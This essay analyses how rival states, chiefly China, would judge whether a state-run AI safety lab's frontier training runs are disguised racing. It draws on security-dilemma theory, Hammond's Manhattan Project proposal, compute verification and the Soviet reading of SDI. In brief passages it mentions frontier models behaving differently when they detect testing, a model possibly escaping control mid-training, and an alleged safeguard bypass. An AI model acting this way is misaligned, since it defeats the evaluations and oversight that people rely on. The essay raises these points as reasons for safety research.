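# How rival states would read a national AI safety lab's frontier training runs

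## What a national AI safety lab would train, and why rivals might doubt its purpose

A national AI safety lab is a laboratory that a state runs or funds and whose stated task is to make advanced AI safe. Several governments already fund such institutes, which examine models built by private companies. Some proposals, such as policy analyst Samuel Hammond's 2023 call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", go further. The state would train its own frontier models so that its researchers could study dangerous behaviour directly and learn how to prevent it.

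A national AI safety lab would operate amid a rivalry over AI, chiefly between China and the United States. A rival government might accept that the lab's purpose is safety. Or it might see the lab as a disguised project to gain military advantage or build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work), and speed up its own programme. Scholars of international politics have studied this sort of problem since the early Cold War, and most of their findings give a safety lab reason to worry.

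### What the lab would do

In a training run, a developer uses computers to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time. No fixed amount of computing marks the frontier, though governments have tried to name one. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The amount of computing was an imperfect measure anyway, since better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations.

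The case for a state lab doing such runs rests on the claim that researchers can study dangerous behaviour only in a model capable of it. They cannot learn whether a model would exploit a hidden software flaw if it is too weak to find one, and they cannot be sure that a method for controlling a small model will control a large one. Hastings-Woodhouse would take it as a sign that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) is relatively easy if remedies for deception and similar faults keep working as models grow. Testing this requires training larger models. She also notes that new abilities can surprise developers, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training was complete, in which case inspecting the finished model would come too late.

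Another weakness of outside testing is that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

None of this quite proves that the state must do the training, since a government could instead demand deep access to a company's run, including partly trained versions of the model. Whether that would work as well is an unsettled technical question, but it matters abroad because a rival's analyst will ask why the government chose to train a model itself when it could have inspected a company's.

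So far governments inspect. In the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary arrangements with the developers. An executive order of 2026 added a voluntary 30-day route by which companies can give the government access to a model before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes the resulting American role as evaluator, early user and security partner, but "not as owner or operator". The same essay finds Beijing steering its private labs through computing supply, procurement and standards, with little need to seize them. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise tests what others make. No state is publicly known to train frontier models under a safety mandate. (A secret lab would not show up in such a search, which is part of what a rival would worry about.)

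### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article in the journal *World Politics*. Groups with no common authority above them fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours gather power too. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in *History and Human Relations* (1951), added a psychological element: each side knows that it means no harm but fails to see that the other cannot observe its intentions.

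*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave analysts a way to use the idea to compare cases. Jervis observed that people within a country can usually make themselves safer without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have fewer such measures. Between the wars, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy big enough to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended.

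Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, roughly whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The other is whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, which later writers call distinguishability. Together they give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
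|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even contented states must arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but all sides may manage to be secure at once |
| **Postures differ visibly** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. Jervis thinks that in most of history, defence has been stronger but offensive and defensive postures have looked alike. Fortresses favour the defender, for example, but the armies that support them can also attack. In such cases, the kind of weapons a state has reveals little about its intentions, but the amount it spends on them is important evidence.

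His examples for the lower row come from nuclear strategy. Missiles on submarines could destroy cities in retaliation but were little use against the other side's submarines, so two powers that relied on them could each build as many as they liked without threatening the other's deterrent. If submarines had been easy to hunt, attack would have had the advantage, but a peaceful state could still have shown its restraint by not preparing to hunt them. A state with land-based missiles could not show restraint in this way, because the same missile could retaliate against a city or strike first at the enemy's silos.

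### Where a safety lab's training run falls

Much of a safety lab's work would resemble the purely defensive measures on Jervis's list, such as warning systems. This work includes testing for dangerous abilities and researching how to read a model's internal workings. The training run is closer to a land-based missile, because it produces a general-purpose model.

In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous abilities. Astra is a general-purpose commercial model. A state lab that trained a comparable model to study loss of control would also have a very powerful tool for breaking into computers. OpenAI assigned the grade itself, but a rival's analyst would hardly be reassured that the warning came from the developer.

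According to the Cairo Review, the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave it to selected organisations responsible for critical software, for defensive use. In June 2026, the US National Security Agency was reported to be using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, the same model was used for defence and offence at about the same time, and the offensive use required a different user but no new training run.

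Jervis treated immobility as the clearest mark of a defensive weapon, since a fort cannot advance into a neighbouring country. Model weights are a file, so whoever holds them can quickly copy them to another agency. A foreign observer can therefore learn rather little from a lab's charter about where its models will end up.

He also saw the difficulty of studying a threat to defend against it. A state whose deterrent is carried by submarines will want to research submarine hunting, because otherwise it cannot know what its opponent might manage or design a defence, but the opponent sees a programme for hunting submarines. The safety lab gives almost exactly the same reason for building dangerous models.

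Spending does not help rivals judge the lab's purpose either. In an ordinary arms competition, a modest budget can signal modest aims when postures look alike. But a safety lab that must work at the frontier has to buy about as much computing as a state that is racing, or it cannot do the work it exists to do. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of what a model can do are imprecise.

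An analyst can weigh evidence about a programme's purpose using the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if the programme is a disguise than if it is honest. Suppose the analyst starts by giving the disguise one chance in three, or odds of 1 to 2. News of a huge training run is about equally probable either way, so the ratio is near 1 and the odds barely change. News that a military cyber unit has the right to use the lab's models might be four times as probable if the programme is a disguise, which would raise the odds to 4 to 2, or two chances in three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a careful analyst should give more weight to facts about custody and access than to the size of the run.

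That puts the lab in the upper row of the table. The column is harder to choose because it depends on whether AI favours attack or defence. Some analysts fear that advanced AI would favour attackers by helping to design biological weapons or find an enemy's hidden submarines. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for the opposite view, that countermeasures could defeat such uses even against a superhuman AI, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Alex Ray's *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* places present-day AI in the doubly dangerous corner, but it changes the axes to whether capabilities progress faster than safety and whether outsiders can see which of the two an organisation mainly invests in. Ray's placement therefore supports the choice of row better than the choice of column.

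A rival's behaviour may depend less on the true balance between attack and defence than on the balance its leaders believe in. Jervis thought that Europe in the 1900s would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood that their technology favoured the defender. They believed it favoured the attacker, and armed and mobilised accordingly. In the same way, a government convinced that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the rest will act as if it were in Jervis's most dangerous case.

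Such a government also feels that it has no time. Jervis argued that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that could survive a rival's head start can wait for clearer evidence. Opponents of a crash programme for the American hydrogen bomb believed the United States could survive a Soviet head start, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A rival that sees AGI the way those advocates saw the hydrogen bomb will act on an ambiguous training run.

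### Three ways to misread a rival

Information is only part of the problem. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes predictable errors by decision-makers, and three of them apply directly to a safety lab.

Governments tend to see a rival as more centralised and purposeful than it is, because they know their own confusion firsthand but see only the results of the rival's. An American safety lab might result from a budget compromise or a quarrel between departments and still look to Beijing like part of a plan. An essay in the Cairo Review describes a possible recent example. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, over an alleged way to bypass its safeguards. The essay portrays cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials as improvising. According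 to the essay, Chinese observers will probably see the episode as confirmation that the leading American labs belong to a national-security apparatus.

People also tend to fit new evidence to old beliefs. (This is the first of the hypotheses Jervis published in 1968, according to the summary on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes.) Some of this is sensible, since nobody can reassess a rival from scratch every day. It does harm when people treat an ambiguous fact as new confirmation. An analyst who already believes that Washington is racing would assign a likelihood ratio well above 1 to the training run that an undecided colleague rated at 1.

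Rivals could also interpret the lab in light of earlier American statements. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic's public statements for too often combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive lead over China. Readers in Beijing who have heard the two claims together may assume that a new safety lab is also meant to preserve that lead.

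The error Butterfield noticed, assuming that one's own good intentions are obvious, may do the most harm because it also leads a state to misread its rival's response. Jervis illustrates it with the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. If the innocent have nothing to fear, a Soviet objection is proof of Soviet guilt. American officials who were certain that their lab existed for safety could reason the same way about a Chinese protest, or about a Chinese lab founded in response.

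### When the suspicion is right

These errors combine in what Jervis called the spiral model. Two states that want only security arm against each other, and each mistakes the other's reaction for hostility, so firmness makes matters worse. The deterrence model describes the opposite danger, where an aggressor concludes that states satisfied with the status quo lack the strength or the will to resist, and reassurance makes matters worse. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government in either model wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply, but the mistaken policy is firmness in the spiral model and reassurance in the deterrence model.

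Jervis did not think the spiral model always applied. British leaders who had learned from the First World War to fear needless conflict treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and their policy helped destroy Europe. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise when he worked out that a later article by Jervis denied that the security dilemma had caused even the Cold War, the spiral model's most natural example.

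The evidence on AI gives some support to both the spiral model and the deterrence model. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold, which would be a spiral. A Chinese analyst who preferred the deterrence model could quote Hastings-Woodhouse, who expects that the ultimate goal of a centralised government AGI project would probably be "attaining AGI capabilities before its adversaries", and asks its leaders to plan how they would use a decisive advantage without violence. She takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI development, and most of her paper is about pauses, audits and a board able to stop the work. But the analyst could read the goal in her paper, while her safeguards are mostly internal procedures that would be hard to observe from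 another country.

Rivals could doubt the lab's purpose even if its founders were honest about it, because leaders change. Jervis notes, in discussing an American nuclear doctrine of the 1970s, that no government can bind its successors. Even if Moscow trusted the administration of the day, it had no guarantee about the next one. Likewise, a new president would inherit the weights of models trained purely for safety research and could use them for something else.

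### What could persuade a suspicious rival

Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, so states that seek only security can end up competing even if none of them makes a mistake. Glaser and the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguish these states from those that want more than security, which Glaser calls greedy, and ask how a security-seeking state could prove that it is not greedy. Their answer is the costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating.

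The act can reassure a rival only if a security-seeker would lose less by taking it than it would gain from being believed, and a greedy state would lose more by taking it than it would gain by deceiving its rival. The second condition is hard to meet in AI, because a racing state would gain a great deal if its rival stood still.

Rendall and colleagues propose that a state share its solutions to the alignment problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal cooperative intentions. Sharing would be useful, but it is a weak signal because, by their own reasoning, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. A state bent on winning the race therefore has the same motive to share as a cooperative one, and gives up little by doing so.

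Acts that would seriously set back a racing state tend to set back an honest lab too. A lab that kept its models well below the frontier would convince rivals but lose its reason to exist. A racing state would find it hard to accept foreign inspectors inside its training centre, but an honest lab would also have to fear that they might steal the weights or learn its methods. Jervis thought inspection could relieve immediate worries and give warning, but conceded that even a perfect system could not rule out later aggression. He also recommended breaking a large bargain into small exchanges, so that a single betrayal gains little. A lab could similarly open one evaluation to inspectors before opening a whole training run.

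A safety lab's announcements may have some effect on what rivals believe about its purpose. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a model of crisis bargaining in which statements alone can change an adversary's beliefs about intentions. The result applies only loosely here, because the threatened states in Trager's model are responding to signs of hostility, whereas a safety lab's announcement is a reassurance, and a disguised programme would announce the same thing.

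Nobody can work out from theory how often rivals believe such reassurances, so the evidence has to come from programmes that made comparable claims. For each programme, it helps to know separately what the rival could see, what it concluded and what it did. A government may see a good deal and still conclude the worst, or conclude the worst and do very little because it lacks money or is confident in its own position.

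## Samuel Hammond's AI safety Manhattan Project, as a rival's analyst would read it

Since no government is known to have built such a lab, a rival's analyst would have to start from a plan for one. Samuel Hammond published a fairly detailed plan in May 2023, first as a Politico essay and a week later, at greater length, as *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. Hammond was writing for American readers, but an analyst in Beijing would read the plan to find out what the lab could do to China.

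### What Hammond proposed

Hammond's plan would compel the heads of the leading AI companies (he names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) to join a public-private venture. Officials would oversee it from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The government would own the data centres and run them under the highest security, with an air gap (no connection to outside networks) so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.

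The plan sorts research into tiers by risk, as biologists do with laboratories. Companies could carry on freely with low-risk work, which Hammond calls green. For orange work, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), they would disclose their plans in confidence and accept safety tests and outside audits. Red work would include very large training runs, which companies could carry out only in the government's secured data centres, some of them top secret.

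Hammond wants the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it has reason to think are dangerous. He argues that market forces leave many kinds of model unexplored, so nobody learns what a much larger model can do until it becomes economical for a company to build one. A state could pay for that model years earlier and study it in isolation. It could also train models to misbehave on purpose, or train inefficient ones that are easier to interpret. He thought several billion dollars would be enough. For comparison, he put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money.

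Hammond admits that the project might go straight to creating a superintelligence, but he would rather take that risk under controlled conditions. He writes that if control proves as hard as the pessimists expect, the project could provide firm grounds for "shutting it all down".

An analyst inclined to trust Hammond could point to the civilian overseer and the outside scientists who would get access to large models. Hammond also wants independent alignment groups such as Redwood Research to influence the research priorities, or even run the project.

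A more suspicious analyst would focus on other passages. Hammond named his project after a weapons programme, and he explains that the original aimed to "master" atomic weaponry rather than slow its construction. His project would also include a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own needs, and the essay doesn't exclude the armed forces or the intelligence agencies from using it. He wants the United States to write safety rules at home first and take them abroad later. His precedent is a 1946 American report on controlling atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan Washington based on it.

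Even friendly readers can lose the distinction between a project for safety and a project for advantage. In June 2025 Hammond was interviewed for *The Narrow Path*, an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. A host recalled his idea as a Manhattan Project for AI and asked how it would maintain America's competitive advantage. Hammond answered that he had written about AI safety, and the host conceded that he might have "co-opted it a little bit". Hammond added that he had criticised the idea of a "secret black site" where the federal government would build AI, because it would be dangerous and slower than leaving the work to companies. Earlier in the interview, however, he had said that his first recommendation is always to do whatever it takes to keep the American and Western lead in AI. More recently, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he called superintelligence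 "an urgent question of national readiness". These statements are consistent with a sincere wish for safety, but a rival's file on the proposal would contain all of them.

Several Western writers expect rival states to react with hostility to any American state AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that one would probably alarm other nations, which might see it as a Manhattan Project for AI even if its leaders did not call it that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which such a project outpaces China and stays under control but does not achieve superintelligence. Global power hardly shifts in this scenario, yet Beijing still condemns the project as a bid for strategic monopoly. These are guesses about Chinese behaviour by people outside China, and they concern openly competitive projects. Hammond's project would have a safety charter, so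 much of the reaction would depend on whether a foreign analyst could distinguish it from a competitive one.

### What a foreign analyst could see

Chip purchases would be fairly easy to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that suppliers' statements, news reports and social media posts can also reveal a large data centre. But chip purchases wouldn't distinguish an honest lab from a disguised one, because both need the same chips to train the same model.

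The lab's mix of chips might partly reveal its purpose to a rival's analyst. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on how far states can tell civilian AI from military AI, cites research suggesting that chips designed for running finished models will be distinguishable from chips designed for training. A lab that only studies its model should need fewer chips for running it than a state that means to use the model throughout its armed forces. The difference might be modest, since safety testers also have to run a model many times.

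The lab's power supply would reveal roughly how big it is and where it is. A hundred thousand H100s, Nvidia chips used for training, draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites can detect the waste heat and transmission lines of sites this large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power use of the largest to that of a small city. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, though they caution that the figure rests on a single open study.

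Satellites cannot show what the chips are computing, however, and adapting a safety lab's model for military use would take much less work than training it. Hickey notes that fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular job, costs far less than the original run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Satellites can therefore detect the original training run, which looks the same at an honest lab and a disguised one, but would probably miss the fine-tuning that distinguishes them.

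An honest lab and a disguised one would both vet their staff. Hammond's companies would need clearance for red projects, and an honest lab has every reason to screen out people who could steal a dangerous model. A rival would therefore learn more from the staff's backgrounds than from the vetting. It can follow researchers' job changes, and a lab that hired interpretability specialists would look different from one that hired weapons engineers and cyber operators. But a disguised lab might still recruit well-known safety researchers, because armed forces also want models that obey.

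Which ministry funds the lab is probably the most useful thing an outsider can easily learn. Someone who wanted only safety, and who cared about foreign opinion, would choose a civilian ministry, which a military planner would find inconvenient. Hammond's two suggested hosts, the Energy Department and NIST, would look different from abroad because the Energy Department also maintains the American stockpile of nuclear warheads. Common Dreams' opinion piece *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* says the department has itself called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Even a lab under NIST might end up answering to someone else. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the president has put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new body for superintelligence.

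Secrecy is weaker evidence of a disguised lab than it first appears, because an honest lab also has to hide the weights of a dangerous model and the methods for making it misbehave. Hammond's top-secret sites therefore follow from his safety aim. A rival might tell the two apart by how much they hide, since an honest lab could announce a run, its size and the tests that followed, whereas a disguised lab would want to conceal whole runs. Secrecy also tends to fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A spy could help an honest lab by confirming that its work was what it claimed, if the spy's superiors believed the reports.

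Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that a Manhattan-style AGI project could set off the militarised race that the United States wants to avoid. They would model it on the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. An open programme would give foreign analysts more to look at. But Chessen and Martell also credit Apollo with American dominance in space and with guidance and propulsion technology that served military purposes, and an analyst in Beijing might well take note of those results.

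Regular safety publications are slight evidence that the lab really does safety work. A disguised lab would probably publish less because its best people would be busy with other work, but it could still publish enough to look like a safety lab.

Official statements favour the suspicious reading, and the lab's scientists would have no control over them. The US government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. The government would probably talk the same way about a safety lab, if only because Congress funds competition with China more readily. An analyst should therefore treat such talk as only weak evidence that the lab is a disguise. It would be rarer and more useful evidence if the talk stopped when the lab opened.

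### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the analyst starts with a probability of 0.30 that the lab is a disguise, which gives odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Each of these observations then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a disguise | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Huge compute | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
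| Defence or intelligence funding | 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Regular safety publications | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

(The multiplication assumes that, among honest labs and among disguised ones, the observations are independent of one another. If defence ministries tended to buy more chips than civilian ones, the analyst would have to adjust the ratios.)

The analyst concludes that the lab is probably honest, but the leaders must still decide whether to speed up their own programme. That decision depends on how much each mistake would harm them. Let *p* be the probability that the lab is disguising a hostile programme, *L* the loss from leaving such a programme unanswered, *C* the cost of accelerating, and *S* the added danger of provoking an honest rival.

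If the state holds back, its expected loss is *pL*. If it accelerates, it pays *C* in any case, and it also suffers *S* if the lab was honest, which makes *C* + (1 − *p*)*S*. Accelerating is the better choice when *pL* exceeds that sum. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* > (*C* + *S*) / (*L* + *S*).

With *L* = 10, *C* = 1 and *S* = 2, the threshold is 3/12, or 0.25. The state accelerates even though it thinks the lab is probably honest. The analyst's first guess of 0.30 was already above the threshold, and the later evidence didn't change the decision. If the analyst had learned nothing about the funding, the safety publications would have lowered the probability to about 0.26, still just above the threshold.

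If *S* is 6 and the other values stay the same, the threshold rises to 7/16, or 0.44, and the same state with the same analyst holds back. The decision changes at an *S* of about 5.2.

*S* depends largely on what the rival's leaders think of AI. If they accelerate when the other state is honest about its lab, they may provoke it to drop its precautions and race too. If they believe advanced AI is hard to control, they will think an accident on either side could harm both, and *S* will be large. *The Manhattan Trap* would add the danger of war between the racers, and argues that this danger makes mutual restraint best for all states. Leaders who regard AI as a useful technology with ordinary risks would put *S* near the bottom of the range and accelerate on weaker evidence than more worried leaders would need. A safety lab could therefore affect its rival's behaviour by producing convincing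 evidence that powerful models are dangerous, even if nobody abroad changed their minds about the lab's purpose. But that evidence would come only after the training run, and the rival might decide whether to accelerate when the lab was announced.

*L* also depends on what leaders believe. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing assumes that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that some other state is racing or soon will. In the example, *L* is large only for leaders who believe in that advantage. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal. If he is right, Beijing might put *L* at 5 instead of 10. The threshold would then be 3/7, or 0.43, even with the low *S* of 2, and China would hold back.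 An *L* of 5 would also fit leaders who see the full danger but expect acceleration to avert only half of it.

Small errors can change the decision. If the analyst in the case with *S* = 6 had overlooked the safety publications, the probability would have been 0.46, and the state would have accelerated, perhaps against an honest lab. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed the project had been reckless largely because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. The project had even accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first bomb test.

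The lab's founders can change at least one of these numbers by choosing civilian funding. A ratio of 2 for defence funding might mean that 60 per cent of disguised labs take such money and 30 per cent of honest ones do. Civilian funding would then have a ratio of 0.40 to 0.70, or 0.57. A lab with civilian funding and regular safety publications would bring the analyst's probability down to 0.16, which is below all the thresholds above. This works only if the analyst believes the civilian ministry really funds the lab.

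A formula with two options also omits others, such as trying to slow a rival down. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several American analysts concluded from the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that the United States should curtail China's AI efforts, for example through export controls, and did not need to accelerate its own.

A rival might also believe the lab's safety aims are sincere and still object to the training run. Hammond accepts some risk of producing a superintelligence in the lab, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that other states' survival is in danger if the state that builds one loses control of it. Accelerating its own AI work would not protect a rival from that, so a government that took the danger seriously might consider disabling the lab instead.

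### Whether a state lab is news

One objection is that none of this arithmetic matters, because American companies already train frontier models and Beijing has already responded to them. Chan's written testimony describes American data centres reaching gigawatt scale and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips. If everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, he says, the United States would hold the decisive advantage. If reports that the National Security Agency uses Mythos are right, American intelligence agencies can also obtain a strong model without a state lab. On this view, another American lab, no better equipped than the companies, would add little to *L*.

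The objection is sound for a modest lab, but Hammond wants one that goes well beyond the companies. Several billion dollars might have bought that in 2023, but Chessen and Martell expected that training a single model could cost as much as $100 billion by 2027. By their estimate, that is what the Manhattan Project or Apollo spent in a year, scaled to today's economy. China would certainly notice a government spending that much on one laboratory. With Hammond's original budget, the lab would probably train weaker models than the companies do. That might reassure China, but it would not give the government the early look at future models that was Hammond's reason for the project.

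Ownership matters as well as size, because a company can refuse its government. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to sign a Defense Department contract unless the department promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain threat", which would have forced large firms such as Amazon and Google to stop doing business with it, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was still in court and in private negotiations when the article appeared in May 2026.

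A state lab could hardly sue the Pentagon. Its directors might resist an order, but they would do so inside the government, where a foreign analyst would be less likely to hear about it. But the Anthropic case also showed how hard Washington will press a company that resists. An analyst who already sees the American labs as part of the national-security apparatus may see little difference between coercing a lab and owning one. The argument from ownership is therefore most convincing to rivals who already believed the companies were independent.

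A possible change of government is a stronger reply. Suppose the probability that a later administration would turn an honest lab to military ends is 0.2, another invented number. The analyst's probability then rises from 0.41 to 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2, or 0.53. This is above the higher threshold of 0.44, so the cautious state with *S* = 6 accelerates too. A new administration could also take control of a private company, but it would need a contract, a law or a seizure, any of which would give foreign governments some warning. A state lab might need only an internal order.

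### Private capabilities, public alignment

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, suggests how state projects could share safety work without giving up their lead. It assumes that states will take over AGI development and classify much of it ("private" in the title means secret). They would keep control of their capabilities but publish their alignment methods, including the code, training procedures, evaluation benchmarks and results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Third parties would reproduce the results before a state deployed a model, and international inspectors would check compliance, as they do for nuclear materials.

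Hammond's plan is less open. It would give outside scientists access to large models, but companies would reveal their riskier plans only in confidence, and the red sites would not have to publish their findings.

The LessWrong post argues that a state can publish its alignment methods and keep its lead while making everyone safer, because these methods help a state control its AI but do not help it train a bigger model. But publishing them is a weak signal because the state gives up so little, and the same is true of the shared alignment solutions that Rendall and colleagues propose.

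The post acknowledges that some methods improve both alignment and capability, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It would try to remove the details that help with capabilities and accept a small loss where this proved impossible. A racing state would be most reluctant to give away those details, so releasing them would do more to convince a rival than publishing many harmless papers. Removing them to protect the lead would therefore make the publications much less persuasive.

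Publication might also lead the rival to race, which supporters of the idea would not expect. With *S* = 6, the publications lowered the probability of a disguise from 0.46 to 0.41 and so persuaded the state to hold back. But if the methods do make advanced AI easier to control, they also make racing less dangerous, and the rival's leaders may lower *S*. If they lowered it to 4, the threshold would fall to 5/14, or 0.36, and the state would accelerate after all. The resulting race would be safer than one without shared methods, which is the post's main aim, but the policy would have failed to avoid provoking a race.

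Hickey argues that uncertainty about what a rival's models can do makes it harder to tell civilian projects from military ones, especially since militaries usually test their systems covertly. A foreign analyst who received alignment papers but no information about the models behind them would have to guess how powerful those models were. The analyst would probably learn more about this from the inspectors than from the papers, if a secretive government let the inspectors in.

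According to the post, state agencies are unlikely to open up voluntarily, so democratic institutions should compel them. A legal duty to publish would give a rival better evidence than a lab's habit of publishing, partly because the duty would outlast the officials who founded the lab. A later administration that wanted to stop publishing would have to repeal the law or break it. Foreign analysts could read about a repeal in the newspapers, and if the government broke the law, they would eventually notice that the lab had stopped publishing.

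## How the Soviet Union read the Strategic Defense Initiative

Hammond's lab is only a proposal, but in 1983 the United States announced a real programme that it said was for protection. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, was research into ways of shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet officials had to decide whether to believe Washington's account of it. Historians can now read enough of the officials' papers to compare their conclusions with their actions.

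### What Reagan announced

President Reagan presented the idea on television on 23 March 1983. In the passage published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he said that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but that he wanted something better to rely on. He hoped for defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and he said the United States sought neither military superiority nor political advantage. He conceded that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80 per cent of the address argued for rearming against the Soviet threat, so a listener in Moscow heard the promise of protection as part of a case for more weapons.

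The Defense Department set up an organisation to run the programme in 1984. By June 1987 its managers had endorsed a plan to deploy a shield in three phases, according to the CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987), a secret study the agency later released. From 1992 the United States would put interceptors on the ground and in orbit to destroy missiles by hitting them, then add more interceptors and better sensors from 1996 and beam weapons in space from 1999. The official criteria for going ahead required that the Soviet Union find the system too costly, too difficult or too unattractive militarily to overwhelm (Reagan Library, 2025).

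By the end of the twentieth century, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI and had no working system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

### Why a shield could look like preparation for an attack

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to strike back. Their reasoning held even if the shield worked less well than Reagan hoped, because it would only have to stop the missiles that survived an American first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and the American shield can stop 100. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 900 missiles get through. But if the United States attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop all 100 that the Soviet Union has left to retaliate with.

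The same arithmetic explains why Soviet negotiators refused to discuss cuts in missiles without limits on defences. If both sides cut their forces to 200 missiles each, an American first strike would have to destroy only 100 Soviet missiles before the shield could stop the other 100.

The nuclear-weapons researcher Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet response mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. He notes that American intelligence agencies reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences. In an estimate from the same period, they judged that Soviet planners would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack, but would value them against the weakened retaliation that would follow a Soviet first strike. So the Soviet suspicion followed from a theory that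 both sides held, and Washington could have predicted it.

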